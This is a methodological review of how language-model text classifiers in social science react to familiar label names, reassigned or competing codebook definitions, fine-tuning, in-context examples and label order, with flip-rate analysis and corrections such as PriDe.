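If familiar names cause the failure, replacing them with meaningless identifiers should make the definitions easier to follow. Mishra and colleagues tried this in a different version of the experiment. They swapped the definitions of just two labels in each codebook, such as "protest" and "rally", and added labelled examples to the prompt. The examples kept their original labels, so the new definitions had to compete with the examples as well as with the names. The table gives weighted F1 scores, with the reassigned definitions counted as correct:

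| Dataset | Mistral-7B, familiar names | Mistral-7B, neutral names | Llama 3.3 70B, familiar names | Llama 3.3 70B, neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest reports | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.279 | 0.454 |
| Political violence | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.418 |
| Party platforms | 0.415 | 0.416 | 0.433 | 0.538 |

Replacing the label names with neutral ones helped both models a great deal on the protest reports. "Protest" and "rally" are everyday words with strong meanings, and 87% of the texts belonged to one of those two categories, so swapping them could affect most of the answers. Neutral names made little difference on political violence, where the swapped labels were "assassination" and "terrorism". The examples were probably a bigger obstacle there than the names, because correcting the examples' labels to match the new definitions raised Mistral-7B's score to 0.739 even with the familiar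 names.

The party platforms are less informative because only about 18% of the sentences belonged to the two swapped categories. These prompts also all contained examples, while those in the first experiment had none, so the control can't show how much of the first experiment's result came from the names.

### Training and labelled examples

Researchers often respond to poor accuracy by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on texts people have labelled. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral-7B's F1 score on political violence from 0.53 to 0.82 this way. A score like that could easily convince a researcher that the model had learned to use the codebook.

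Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and repeated the ten rearrangements. Accuracy with the normal codebook improved in all six cases. But when the definitions were reassigned, the models kept the original label 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. They followed the definitions less often on the protest reports. The only reliable increase in following the definitions was two points, for Llama on party platforms.

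This is roughly what the training should produce, because the labels in the training data always followed the original scheme. A model could learn which texts people call "riot" without learning to use the codebook's definition of "riot". Training on many codebooks that define the same names differently might change the result, but neither experiment tested this.

Labelled examples in the prompt have a similar influence. Mishra and colleagues gave the model the labelled training texts most similar to the one it had to classify. For Mistral-7B with the political violence codebook, this raised the F1 score from 0.548 to 0.774. A simple vote among the same examples' labels, without a language model, scored 0.760. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from copying the labels of similar texts.

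Relabelling the examples confirms how much they matter. When Mishra and colleagues reassigned every definition but left the examples unchanged, Mistral-7B scored between 0.021 and 0.025 against the new definitions. Relabelling the examples to match raised its score to between 0.485 and 0.704. The answers adhered much more closely to the new scheme, as Mishra and colleagues report, but this is weak evidence that the model had begun to apply the new definitions. A vote among the relabelled examples would match the new labels as accurately as it matched the old ones, without using any definitions.

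Including the codebook sometimes reduced the influence of the examples. In one test, Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels in the examples only. Among the protest reports that Llama 3.3 70B had previously put in one of those two categories, 69% moved to the other when the prompt contained only the relabelled examples. With the original codebook added, 20% moved. For political violence, adding the codebook lowered the share only from 89% to 79%. In both cases the codebook supplied the list of names along with the definitions, so the names may explain some of the reduction.

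### Better codebooks and unstable answers

A richer codebook can improve accuracy considerably. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to classify what one political actor does to another. The codebook has 15 categories, and small details determine which one applies. An activist who announces a hunger strike is threatening, one who carries it out is protesting, and one who ends it after negotiations is yielding.

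Given only the category names, the four models averaged a macro-F1 score of 0.457 (macro-F1 counts every category equally). Adding short definitions raised the average to 0.574, and adding worked examples and rules for commonly confused categories raised it to 0.633. All four models improved at each step, but an older system with a hand-built decision tree for this codebook still scored much higher, at 0.824.

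He and colleagues then reversed the entries of the richest codebook and ran it again on 312 texts. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 61.9% to 62.5%, but 21.2% of the individual answers did. (With the shorter codebook, 25.5% changed.)

They also tested the codebooks with generic names and with the real names swapped between definitions. With generic names, the weighted F1 score was 0.566 for the shorter codebook and 0.519 for the richer one, not far below the models' accuracy of about 61% with the real names. A prompt with labelled examples but no full definitions scored only 0.152, so the definitions evidently helped the models considerably when the names carried no meaning. With swapped names, the two codebooks scored 0.105 and 0.081. In one case, the swapped codebook used the name AID for the definition of a threat, but the model still labelled a North Korean threat THREATEN.

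He and colleagues point out a serious flaw in these two tests. They renamed the entries but left some of the original names elsewhere in the prompt. The instruction for the richer codebook still included rules such as "protest to request" = PROTEST, and still classified peacekeepers sent to help as AID. The swapped version also kept the original examples of how to format an answer. A model that went on using PROTEST for protests may only have been following the instruction, so He and colleagues say that the tests do not isolate the effect of familiar names. The leftover rules might also explain why the richer codebook did slightly worse than the shorter one. The reversed-order test does not have this problem, because it renamed nothing.

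### Competing definitions of one concept

Someone who read in a codebook that "aid" means threatening another country would probably suspect a printing error, and might reasonably go by the name. None of these experiments gave the codebooks with swapped definitions to people, so nobody knows how far human coders would follow them. A more natural test keeps the label's name but replaces its definition with another that researchers use.

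Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, did this for six concepts, with four or five published definitions of each. They also tested newer models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5. A model could include a text, exclude it, or say that the text lacked the information the definition required. For each pair of definitions, Mamaev and colleagues calculated

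disagreement = texts that received different labels / texts labelled with both definitions

Definition sensitivity is the average of this over all pairs of competing definitions. Any change of wording might alter some answers, so they also paraphrased some definitions without changing the rules. The average disagreement between wordings of the same definition is the paraphrase floor. In the table, definition sensitivity comes first and the paraphrase floor second, both in per cent:

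| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

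In all 18 cases, a new definition changed more answers than a paraphrase did. The figures for protest and assassination are probably higher than they would be for ordinary news, because Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline texts. The figures for hate speech are low partly because the models found very little of it under any definition.

Sonnet's 61.0% for fake news is not good evidence about the definitions. Some definitions require facts about the news outlet, which the single-sentence texts didn't contain. Sonnet also received the texts in batches of up to 50 and tended to give a whole batch the same label. When Mamaev and colleagues reran one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

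The direction of the changes suggests that the models often applied the new rule correctly, which more disagreement alone would not show. The Crowd Counting Consortium's 2021 definition of a protest covers strikes, but its 2024 definition does not. When the 2024 definition replaced the 2021 one, Gemma switched 264 texts from "include" to "exclude" and 10 the other way, Qwen switched 284 and 8, and Sonnet switched 309 and 14. If the new prompt had only made the models' answers less consistent, the changes should have been much more evenly split between the two directions. One text described nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike. All three models included it under the 2021 definition, excluded it under the 2024 one, and cited the rule about workers' pickets.

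The models did not apply the rules perfectly, though. One definition of assassination counts failed attempts, and another is identical except that it requires the victim to die, so any text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the broader one. Of the texts that the models included under the stricter definition, they included only 90.4% to 95.5% under the broader one.

These results can be reconciled with the reassignment experiments. The models here adjusted to a definition of "protest" that excludes strikes, which still describes something most people would call a protest. The reassignment experiments gave the name "protest" a definition of aid, which contradicts the name completely, and the models in those experiments usually followed the name. Newer models may also be better at following definitions in general, but these experiments can't show whether they are, because the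 two kinds used different models and different tasks. Testing this would require giving the swapped codebooks to a model such as Claude Sonnet 5.

### The model's own idea of the concept

Models also differ in how well their existing idea of a concept fits a particular definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied this in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, using datasets of toxic and hateful messages. Their summary for general readers, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example "you are awful at this", which might count as toxic in a gaming dataset but not as hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

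In one study, researchers asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, and measured how close each explanation was to a dataset's official definition. After the researchers adjusted for differences between datasets, models with a closer match tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.41). This doesn't prove that the closer match caused the higher accuracy, but it offers an easy way to compare models before anyone has labelled any texts.

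When Casanova and colleagues gave models a definition from the wrong dataset, the models partly followed it. With narrow definitions of hate speech, they flagged 7 to 12 percentage points too few messages. With the broader definitions that shifted them most, they flagged 9 to 13 points too many. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they were given, so researchers can't use high confidence to judge whether a prompt contains the right definition.

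The correct definition raised average accuracy by only about two points compared with a prompt that just named the task. Across all the prompts with definitions or examples, the models corrected 34.8% of the mistakes they had made with the bare name. These results may overstate how strongly the models resist instructions, because some of the mistakes may reflect errors in the gold labels, which a clearer prompt can't correct, and people disagree a lot about what is toxic.

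### When the codebook is at fault

In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) tried to find out where such errors come from. They gave the Pakistan codebook to Llama 3.3 70B, which did worst on the category "other", with an F1 score of 0.404. It often labeled texts from that category "assassination".

To test whether familiar names had caused the confusion, Tai and Li replaced all 12 with codes such as L001 and kept the definitions. The score for "other" fell to 0.235, so that name had been useful. The average over all the categories fell only from 0.720 to 0.689, and the score for "riot" rose from 0.667 to 0.804. In a second codebook, about politicians who claim credit for European Union decisions, hiding the names made little difference.

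The written rules were a better explanation. The codebook defined "other" mainly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere, and it told coders to use "assassination" when someone finds a body with bullet wounds, even without evidence that the killer had targeted that person. Tai and Li rewrote both entries. On new texts, the score for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535, although the average across all categories barely changed. When meaningless codes replaced the category names, the rewritten definitions still raised "other" from 0.235 to 0.416 on the original sample, so that improvement had to come from the text of the codebook.

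In other cases the gold labels were inconsistent. Some reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' hideouts were labeled as attacks on civilians and very similar ones as attacks on combatants, so no model could match both labels by following a rule.

People have trouble with written codebooks too. Tai and Li cite the study behind the European Union codebook, where trained coders reached an agreement of 0.78 (1 is perfect). Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had evidently settled many cases through training and discussion without writing the answers down. A model that disagrees with their labels may be applying the written codebook as well as anyone could.

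### Using model labels as measurements

Social scientists often use labels as measurements, for example to count protests by year or to test whether protests become more common when food prices rise. Good agreement with human labels supports using a model for this purpose as long as the codebook, the prompt and the kind of text stay the same. It does not show that the model will adjust its labels correctly if the researcher changes a definition.

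The choice of definition can matter more than the choice of model. When Mamaev and colleagues had models classify the same 3,249 texts using five definitions of protest, the share counted as protests ranged from 5.5% to 72.0%. Much of that variation is legitimate, because the definitions cover different events. But a paper that reports only "protests, as labelled by a language model" leaves out the definition, which readers need to interpret its data.

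Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that after a project changes a label's definition, a model may keep applying the old one if it was fine-tuned on the old labels or is still shown old examples. For example, if the project stops counting strikes as protests, the model may still label them as protests. The safest course is to relabel the examples and retrain the model on labels that follow the new definition.

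To check whether a model follows a definition, a researcher can have it label the same texts using the intended definition, a paraphrase of it and a plausible alternative. If the alternative changes no more answers than the paraphrase does, the model may be relying on its own idea of the concept, or the intended and alternative definitions may rarely disagree on those texts. The most useful cases to label by hand are those where the definitions require different answers, such as the nurses' picket. A random sample may contain so few of these cases that a model can score well while getting them all wrong.

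The instability that He and colleagues found needs a separate check because a fifth of the answers can change while the accuracy stays the same, and the new errors may fall on different years or countries. Running the codebook in several orders and repeating the final analysis with each set of labels would show whether the conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

Swapped label names are best used only as a stress test. The results come mostly from small open models, and how often a model follows a nonsensical codebook does not indicate its error rate with a sensible one. The test is most relevant when a project uses a common word in an unusual sense, as CAMEO does when it excludes supportive rallies from "protest". In such cases, a more specific name that matches the definition would remove the conflict.

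## How the order of the labels changes the answer

An experimenter can measure how much a model depends on the order of the labels by running each text with the list in two orders and calculating the flip rate, the share of texts whose predicted category changes. If the labels have identifiers, such as letters, the experimenter must first translate each answer back into a category. B may stand for "link to existing card" in one order and "card lost" in the other, so a model that answers B both times has predicted two different categories.

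### Repeating the same prompt

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave ten model versions 50 reasoning questions and requested a temperature of zero, which should amount to greedy decoding. Reordering the options changed 113 of the 500 answers, but resending the same prompt changed 26. That 5.2% is the noise floor, the rate at which answers change from repetition alone. An experimenter who didn't measure it would attribute all 113 changes to the order.

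Subtracting the floor works well when a model is nearly consistent. When it draws its answers at random, the subtraction can hide a large effect. Suppose there are two labels, and a model chooses "card lost" with probability p in one order and q in the other. Two runs in different orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on the order. Subtracting the average of these two floors leaves

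p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, changing the order moves the probability by 20 percentage points, but the flip rate exceeds the average floor by only 4 points. The comparison also depends on which order the experimenter repeats. The floor is 18% for the first order and 42% for the second, while the flip rate between them is 34%. If the experimenter repeated only the second order, reordering would seem to make the model more consistent.

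### ChatGPT and 42 relations

One of the largest reported effects comes from relation extraction, where a model names the relation between two things in a sentence, such as a person and an employer. In *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sentences from TACRED, a dataset with 42 relations, and shuffled the labels before every prediction. The answer changed for 87.9% of the sentences. For comparison, a program that ignored the sentence and always chose the first label would change its answer 97.6% of the time (41 times out of 42).

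GPT-3.5 also chose labels near the start of the list more often than later ones, a tendency that psychologists call the primacy effect in human memory. Asking the model to reason before answering made almost no difference.

Wang, Cai and colleagues never repeated a prompt unchanged, so they did not measure how often GPT-3.5's answers change by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a rate of 87.9%, but it could account for some of the lower rates they found on other datasets. They also compared GPT-3.5 with BERT, an older model they had trained on labelled examples. BERT's answers never changed, because it had a fixed output for each category and read no list.

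A more serious problem is that the prompt numbered the labels "Label 1", "Label 2" and so on. Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, points out that the published code moved only the names and kept the numbers in order, so whichever name came first was always "Label 1". Small numbers are more common in text than large ones, so GPT-3.5 may have favored low numbers rather than early positions. The high flip rate still shows that the model was unreliable, but the experiment can't show that position was the cause.

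### Separating the identifier from the place

Satla and Nagaraj asked models to pick any one of four meaningless labels, ZK, MP, RV and QT, and varied their order. A version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, regardless of its position. Grok 3 chose whichever label came first in all 50. If RV had always come first, the two models' answers would have looked almost the same, even though one favored a label and the other a position.

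In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated the preference for a letter from the preference for a place in the list, testing 20 models on multiple-choice questions. In one version they shuffled the letters, so that the options might run B, D, A, C, and a preference for the second place would no longer appear as a preference for B. In another they removed the letters and had the model choose the option's text, so that only the preference for a place could remain.

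To measure bias, they took the questions whose right answer was A and calculated the model's accuracy on them, did the same for the other letters, and computed the standard deviation of these accuracies. A model with no preference should score near zero. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Options | Imbalance, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Imbalance, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in the usual order | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
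| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

GPT-3.5's imbalance remained when the letters no longer matched the positions in the list, but nearly disappeared without the letters, so most of the bias came from the letters.

Removing the letters didn't fix the imbalance in every model. LLaMA 30B still strongly preferred certain positions, and the imbalance of two Llama 2 models rose slightly on both tests. The comparison is also less direct for these open models, because Zheng and colleagues scored letters by their probability as the next token but scored options without letters by the average probability of their words, whereas GPT-3.5 wrote its answer in both cases.

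When Zheng and colleagues moved every right answer on MMLU to option A, LLaMA 30B's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, which put it ahead of GPT-3.5 at 65.3%. When they moved every right answer to option D, LLaMA 30B's accuracy fell to 41.2%.

Satla and Nagaraj later tested both kinds of change on 41 model versions and subtracted the noise floor. They used 60 reasoning questions, on subjects such as dates and the positions of shuffled objects. Relabelling changed the identifiers but kept the options in place, while reordering moved each option together with its identifier. The table gives the extra answers that changed, in percentage points:

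| Models | Relabelled | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| 18 versions, temperature of zero requested | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 10 further versions, temperature of zero requested | 11.8 | 16.6 |
| 13 versions, no temperature requested | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Both changes affected the first two groups, and the differences between them are within the margin of error. The third group was almost unaffected, but it contains different models, so its stability may not be due to the temperature setting.

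### Ten newer models on film reviews

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested ten recent models on 200 sentences from film reviews, with five labels from very negative to very positive. One prompt ran from "1: very negative" to "5: very positive", and the other from "1: very positive" to "5: very negative". Both contained 25 labelled examples with matching numbers. The table shows flip rates in per cent:

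| Model | Reversed, temperature 0 | Same prompt repeated, temperature 0.7 | Reversed, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0 | 16.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5 | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 4.5 | 13.0 |
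| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

At a temperature of 0.7, which makes the answers partly random, six of the ten models changed significantly more answers when the label order was reversed than when the same prompt was repeated. The exceptions were the two DeepSeek models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Grok 4.3. Averaged over all ten models, the share of answers that changed was 7.1 points higher with reversal than with repetition.

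Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the bias is universal, because at a temperature of zero every model's confidence interval for the flip rate excluded zero. This is a very weak test, since a flip rate can't be negative and, with 200 texts, their type of interval excludes zero if even one answer changes. They also assumed that a temperature of zero leaves no noise, and didn't repeat the prompt at that setting to check. Satla and Nagaraj found a noise floor of 5.2% at that temperature, so the lowest rates in the first column may be partly noise.

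They may be right, though, that noise hid a real effect in the other four models. A moderate shift in probability adds little to the flip rate of a model whose answers already vary a lot, as the calculation with p and q showed.

Reversing the labels also changes what each number means, so the flip rates in the table combine the effect of order with the effect of unfamiliar numbering. People often use 5 for the best rating. A model that writes 5 for an enthusiastic review under both prompts has changed its answer from very positive to very negative, but because of the number's usual meaning rather than the label's position. A better test of position would keep "5: very positive" and list the labels from 5 down to 1.

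Wang, Zhou and colleagues also rearranged the labelled examples. Changing their order altered between 10.0% and 33.0% of the answers, depending on the model, and moving some or all of them after the text altered between 13.5% and 61.5%. These rates are high partly because an answer counted as changed if any of several arrangements changed it. The 61.5% rate was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose accuracy fell by 26 points when all the examples came last. In that arrangement, the prompt began with the text to classify and an empty label, followed by 25 completed examples, so it may have been unclear which sentence the model should label.

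### The reported rise with word labels

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also varied the prompt for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. With numbered labels, reversing their order changed an average of 12.7% of the model's answers across five datasets. Replacing the numbers with words such as "positive" appeared to raise this rate by 59.5 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

The scoring is a likelier explanation than the words themselves for the much greater sensitivity to order measured with word labels, since "positive" means the same wherever it stands in a list. To compare the two prompts, the researchers converted each number from the reversed list back to its original class, so that 5 became 1 and 4 became 2. They describe this conversion only for numbers. If their program also applied it to words, it would have turned "positive" into "negative" and recorded a flip whenever the model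 gave the same answer twice, unless that answer was "neutral".

This would leave a recognisable pattern. If the answers were spread evenly over the classes, a perfectly consistent model would have a flip rate of 80% on the two datasets with five labels, 67% on the one with three and 100% on the two with two labels, an average of about 85% across the five datasets. In another experiment, Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave four models a short prompt with word labels, and all four had flip rates between 82.0% and 84.0%. It is hard to see why four different models would be almost equally unstable.

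The scoring may still have been correct, because the researchers may instead have swapped the words in the labelled examples, so that favourable reviews carried the label "very negative". A model that ignored these false labels would then have counted as inconsistent. In either case, the 59.5 points would not measure an effect of order.

Removing the description of the labels while keeping the numbers produced a second large rise, of 48.8 points. Only the examples then showed that 1 now meant very positive, so the model may well have reverted to the usual meaning.

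### Evidence of small effects

In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Sonnet sort 2,000 short texts into six emotions, with the labels listed in five different orders. Accuracy averaged 54.2%, and the reported variation was only 0.4 points.

They give no flip rate, and steady accuracy can hide many changed answers, as it did in the codebook experiment, where 21.2% of answers changed. Satla and Nagaraj found that GPT-4o got 39 of 50 questions right before relabelling and 39 right after it, yet 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. The prompt for Claude also asked for a probability for each of the six emotions. Having to rate every label may have reduced the advantage of any one position in the list, although the experiment did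 not test this.

Huang and Zhang (2026) provide better evidence in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a study of how models respond when users disagree with them. Before any disagreement, eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged whether people in short first-person accounts had acted wrongly or acceptably. The verdict listed first in the prompt had an advantage of 2.1 percentage points. When the verdicts had letters, it made no difference which letter stood for which verdict.

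For 82.7% of the combinations of model and account, the model gave the same verdict in all 33 runs, including the 12 with the label order reversed, so these combinations can't contribute to the advantage. If the 2.1 points are an average over all the combinations, the advantage among the rest was about 12 points.

The average also obscures the unusual results for GPT-5 mini, which favoured different positions depending on how it had to answer. When Huang and Zhang asked it to answer again later in the conversation, it favoured the verdict listed first by 15.8 points if it could reply freely, but the verdict listed last by 12.9 points if it had to choose a letter and by 23.3 points if it had to answer yes or no.

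### Why the results differ so much

How often reordering the labels changes the answer probably depends most on how clearly the texts fit one label. Suppose that coming first multiplies a label's odds by 1.5 and coming second divides them by 1.5. If a text fits two labels equally well, each has a 60% probability when listed first and 40% when listed second, so the model always picks the first. If the text favours one label by 95% to 5%, that label's probability is 97% when listed first and 93% when listed second, so the answer stays the same. The same bias can therefore produce a flip rate anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on the texts.

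Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in real answers. When their correction for bias changed a model's answer, the original was usually a low-confidence answer and the new one was usually the model's second choice.

List length explains less than it might seem to. These are the flip rates that Wang, Cai and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 on five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Flip rate |
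|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | Relations between people, companies and places | 42 | 87.9% |
| GoEmotions | Emotions in online comments | 28 | 69.3% |
| BANKING77 | Banking queries | 77 | 35.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Topics of forum posts | 20 | 34.1% |
| MASSIVE | Requests to a voice assistant | 60 | 32.8% |

The longest list of labels had one of the lowest rates. Wang, Cai and colleagues suggest that the model relies on label order when a task is difficult, and relation extraction was hard for models at the time.

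When Wang, Zhou and colleagues merged five sentiment labels into three in an experiment with Qwen3-8B, the flip rate fell by 16.3 points and accuracy rose by 25.0. With two labels, the flip rate was 17.3 points lower than with five and accuracy was 43.9 points higher. But merging "negative" with "very negative" also removes one of the hardest distinctions, and the two-label version left out the neutral texts. To isolate the effect of list length, an experimenter could add labels that plainly fit none of the texts and see whether the flip rate rises.

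Mistral 7B scored very low with all 77 banking intents in one prompt. Because the labels were in one fixed order, the score doesn't show whether the model gave too little weight to the later labels or couldn't handle the prompt as a whole.

The letters that label the categories are another source of disagreement. If an experiment reorders the category names but leaves A, B and C in place, it also changes which letter goes with which category, so it measures preferences for letters and positions together. Moving each letter with its category, or using no letters, comes closer to measuring the effect of position.

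How much the order of the options appears to change a model's answers also depends on how the answers are read. *Look at the Text* shuffled the options of MMLU questions and measured the entropy of each model's answers, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 2 if it spreads its answers evenly over four options. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 when answers were read from first-token probabilities and 0.68 when they were read from the written text. For Gemma 7B, it was 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral 7B, which usually began its answer with the letter it had chosen, both methods gave 0.52. So for models that don't start with the letter, part of the instability comes from reading the wrong token.

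### Why early labels might have an advantage

Wang, Cai and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 learned its preference for early labels from people, through its training text and human feedback. They did not test this, and there are other explanations that don't depend on people having the same habit.

One possible explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Morita describes work by Xiao and colleagues, who found that language models attend heavily to the first few tokens of a text regardless of their content. But the first tokens of a prompt are usually part of the instruction, so this effect alone does not explain why the first label in a list further down should have an advantage.

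Whether a model reads in one direction or two may also matter. Most chat models are one-directional, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model processes the first label without any information about the others, but it can use the first label when processing every later one. In a two-directional model such as BERT, every token can draw on the whole input. Morita argues that the transformer, the design behind both kinds of model, has no built-in way to track order apart from the position information added to its input, so its primacy effect must come from the training data or the task. This argument suits two-directional models better, because one-directional models already treat early and late tokens differently by design.

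The comparison between GPT-3.5 and BERT can't settle the question, because BERT's input didn't include the list. A fair test would give the same written list to a one-directional and a two-directional model with similar training.

Morita's own experiment shows that a network can develop a primacy effect without any human text. Morita gave small networks a sequence of random numbers, then tested whether they could identify if particular numbers had appeared in it. A structured state-space model, which compresses its input into a fixed-size memory, was most accurate for the numbers at the start. An LSTM, an older type of network, was equally accurate for all positions. Transformers made no errors, so their accuracy could not be compared across positions. The result weakens the case that primacy must come from human text, but it is little evidence about the transformers behind most chat models.

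These order effects seem unlikely to have a single cause. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent preference for particular letters across LLaMA models of different sizes, even though the models had the same training data. Some models also avoid the first option. In Satla and Nagaraj's tests, where every option was acceptable, models chose the first one more often than an even split would predict in 266 of 711 comparisons, and less often in 211.

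### Averaging over several orders

Telling a model to be fair doesn't seem to help. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias, its imbalance on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the imbalance only to 4.5.

A more dependable method is to run the same question with the options in several orders and average each option's probabilities. There are n! possible orders of n options, so trying them all takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five. Rotating the list, by moving the first label to the end each time, puts each label in every position once and takes only n runs. That is still 77 runs per message for the bank's full list. Rotation also leaves most labels next to the same neighbours, so it can't average out an effect that one label has on the next.

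Wang, Zhou and colleagues tried a simpler average for ordered labels. They averaged the class numbers from the normal and reversed prompts and rounded the result. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points. They report no flip rate for this method because it combines the two answers that a flip rate would compare. The rounding can also bias the results. With two classes numbered 1 and 2, every disagreement averages 1.5 and rounds to 2, so in a hate-speech task where class 2 is "hate", every text on which the two prompts disagree would receive that label.

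### How PriDe works

Zheng and colleagues designed a correction called PriDe to get most of the benefit of averaging at a lower cost. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two things, a fixed preference for that letter and the model's belief in the option beside it:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option beside the letter)

If the list goes through a full rotation, every option stands beside every letter once. Multiplying together a letter's probabilities from all the rotations therefore includes each belief exactly once, whichever letter it is. The beliefs contribute the same factor to every letter and cancel when the results are rescaled. What remains is the prior:

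prior(letter) ∝ [P₁(letter) × P₂(letter) × … × Pₙ(letter)]^(1/n)

Here P₁ to Pₙ are the letter's probabilities in the n rotations. In an invented example with two labels, the model prefers A whatever it stands for:

| Order | P(A) | P(B) | Answer before correction | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: card lost; B: card not working | 0.60 | 0.40 | card lost | card not working |
| A: card not working; B: card lost | 0.80 | 0.20 | card not working | card not working |

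For A, the square root of 0.60 × 0.80 is about 0.69. For B, the square root of 0.40 × 0.20 is about 0.28. Rescaling these to sum to one gives a prior of 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B. In the first order, dividing by the prior gives 0.60/0.71 ≈ 0.85 for "card lost" and 0.40/0.29 ≈ 1.38 for "card not working". The corrected answer is "card not working" in both orders.

PriDe reduces the number of runs by rotating the options for only a small sample of questions, such as 5%. It averages the priors from this sample and uses the result for all the other questions, which then need one run each. With four options, the average is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 runs per question. Because A always comes first, the prior covers letter and position together, and there is no need to separate them.

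Across the 20 models, PriDe reduced the imbalance more than averaging did when both used the same small amount of computation. A prior estimated on one subject also worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe needs the model's probabilities. GPT-3.5 did not provide them, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them by drawing 100 answers, which uses up much of the computation PriDe saves.

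### Where PriDe and calibration failed

Correcting first-token probabilities is of limited use if they don't match what the model writes. *Look at the Text* found that the first-token answer differed from the written answer more than half the time for Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B. Both models' uncorrected written answers were also less imbalanced than their first-token answers corrected with PriDe.

PriDe also failed to reduce flips when Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B. The flip rate rose by 0.7 points and accuracy rose by 0.9. Contextual calibration raised the flip rate by 3.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.9.

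PriDe may have failed because Wang, Zhou and colleagues used only the normal and reversed lists, not a full rotation. With five labels, the number 3 stood for "neutral" in both lists, and the number 1 stood only for the two extremes. The probabilities the model assigns to the labels' meanings therefore don't cancel as the method requires, and the estimated prior for 3 includes the model's probability that the texts are neutral.

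A full rotation might not have solved the problem either. PriDe and calibration both give each number a single weight. If a model still uses 5 for good reviews and 1 for bad ones when the list is reversed, it uses 5 too often for good reviews and too rarely for bad ones, and no single weight for 5 can correct both errors. PriDe was designed to remove a constant preference for certain identifiers or positions, and these results are only weak evidence against its ability to do that.

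### Comparing texts instead of choosing labels

Another approach is to have the model compare the new text with examples whose labels the experimenter already knows. Wang, Zhou and colleagues adapted one version from LAMPO, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2024. The prompt pairs the new sentence with one example at a time, and the model picks the more positive of the two. It makes each comparison twice, once in each order, and a program counts conflicting answers as a tie. With 25 examples, each new sentence takes 50 runs.

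Qwen3-8B did worse, with accuracy falling by 8.9 points and the flip rate rising by 27.8. But this flip rate isn't comparable with that of an ordinary list, because the "reversed" version asked which sentence was more negative. A model can answer that question badly without being sensitive to label order.

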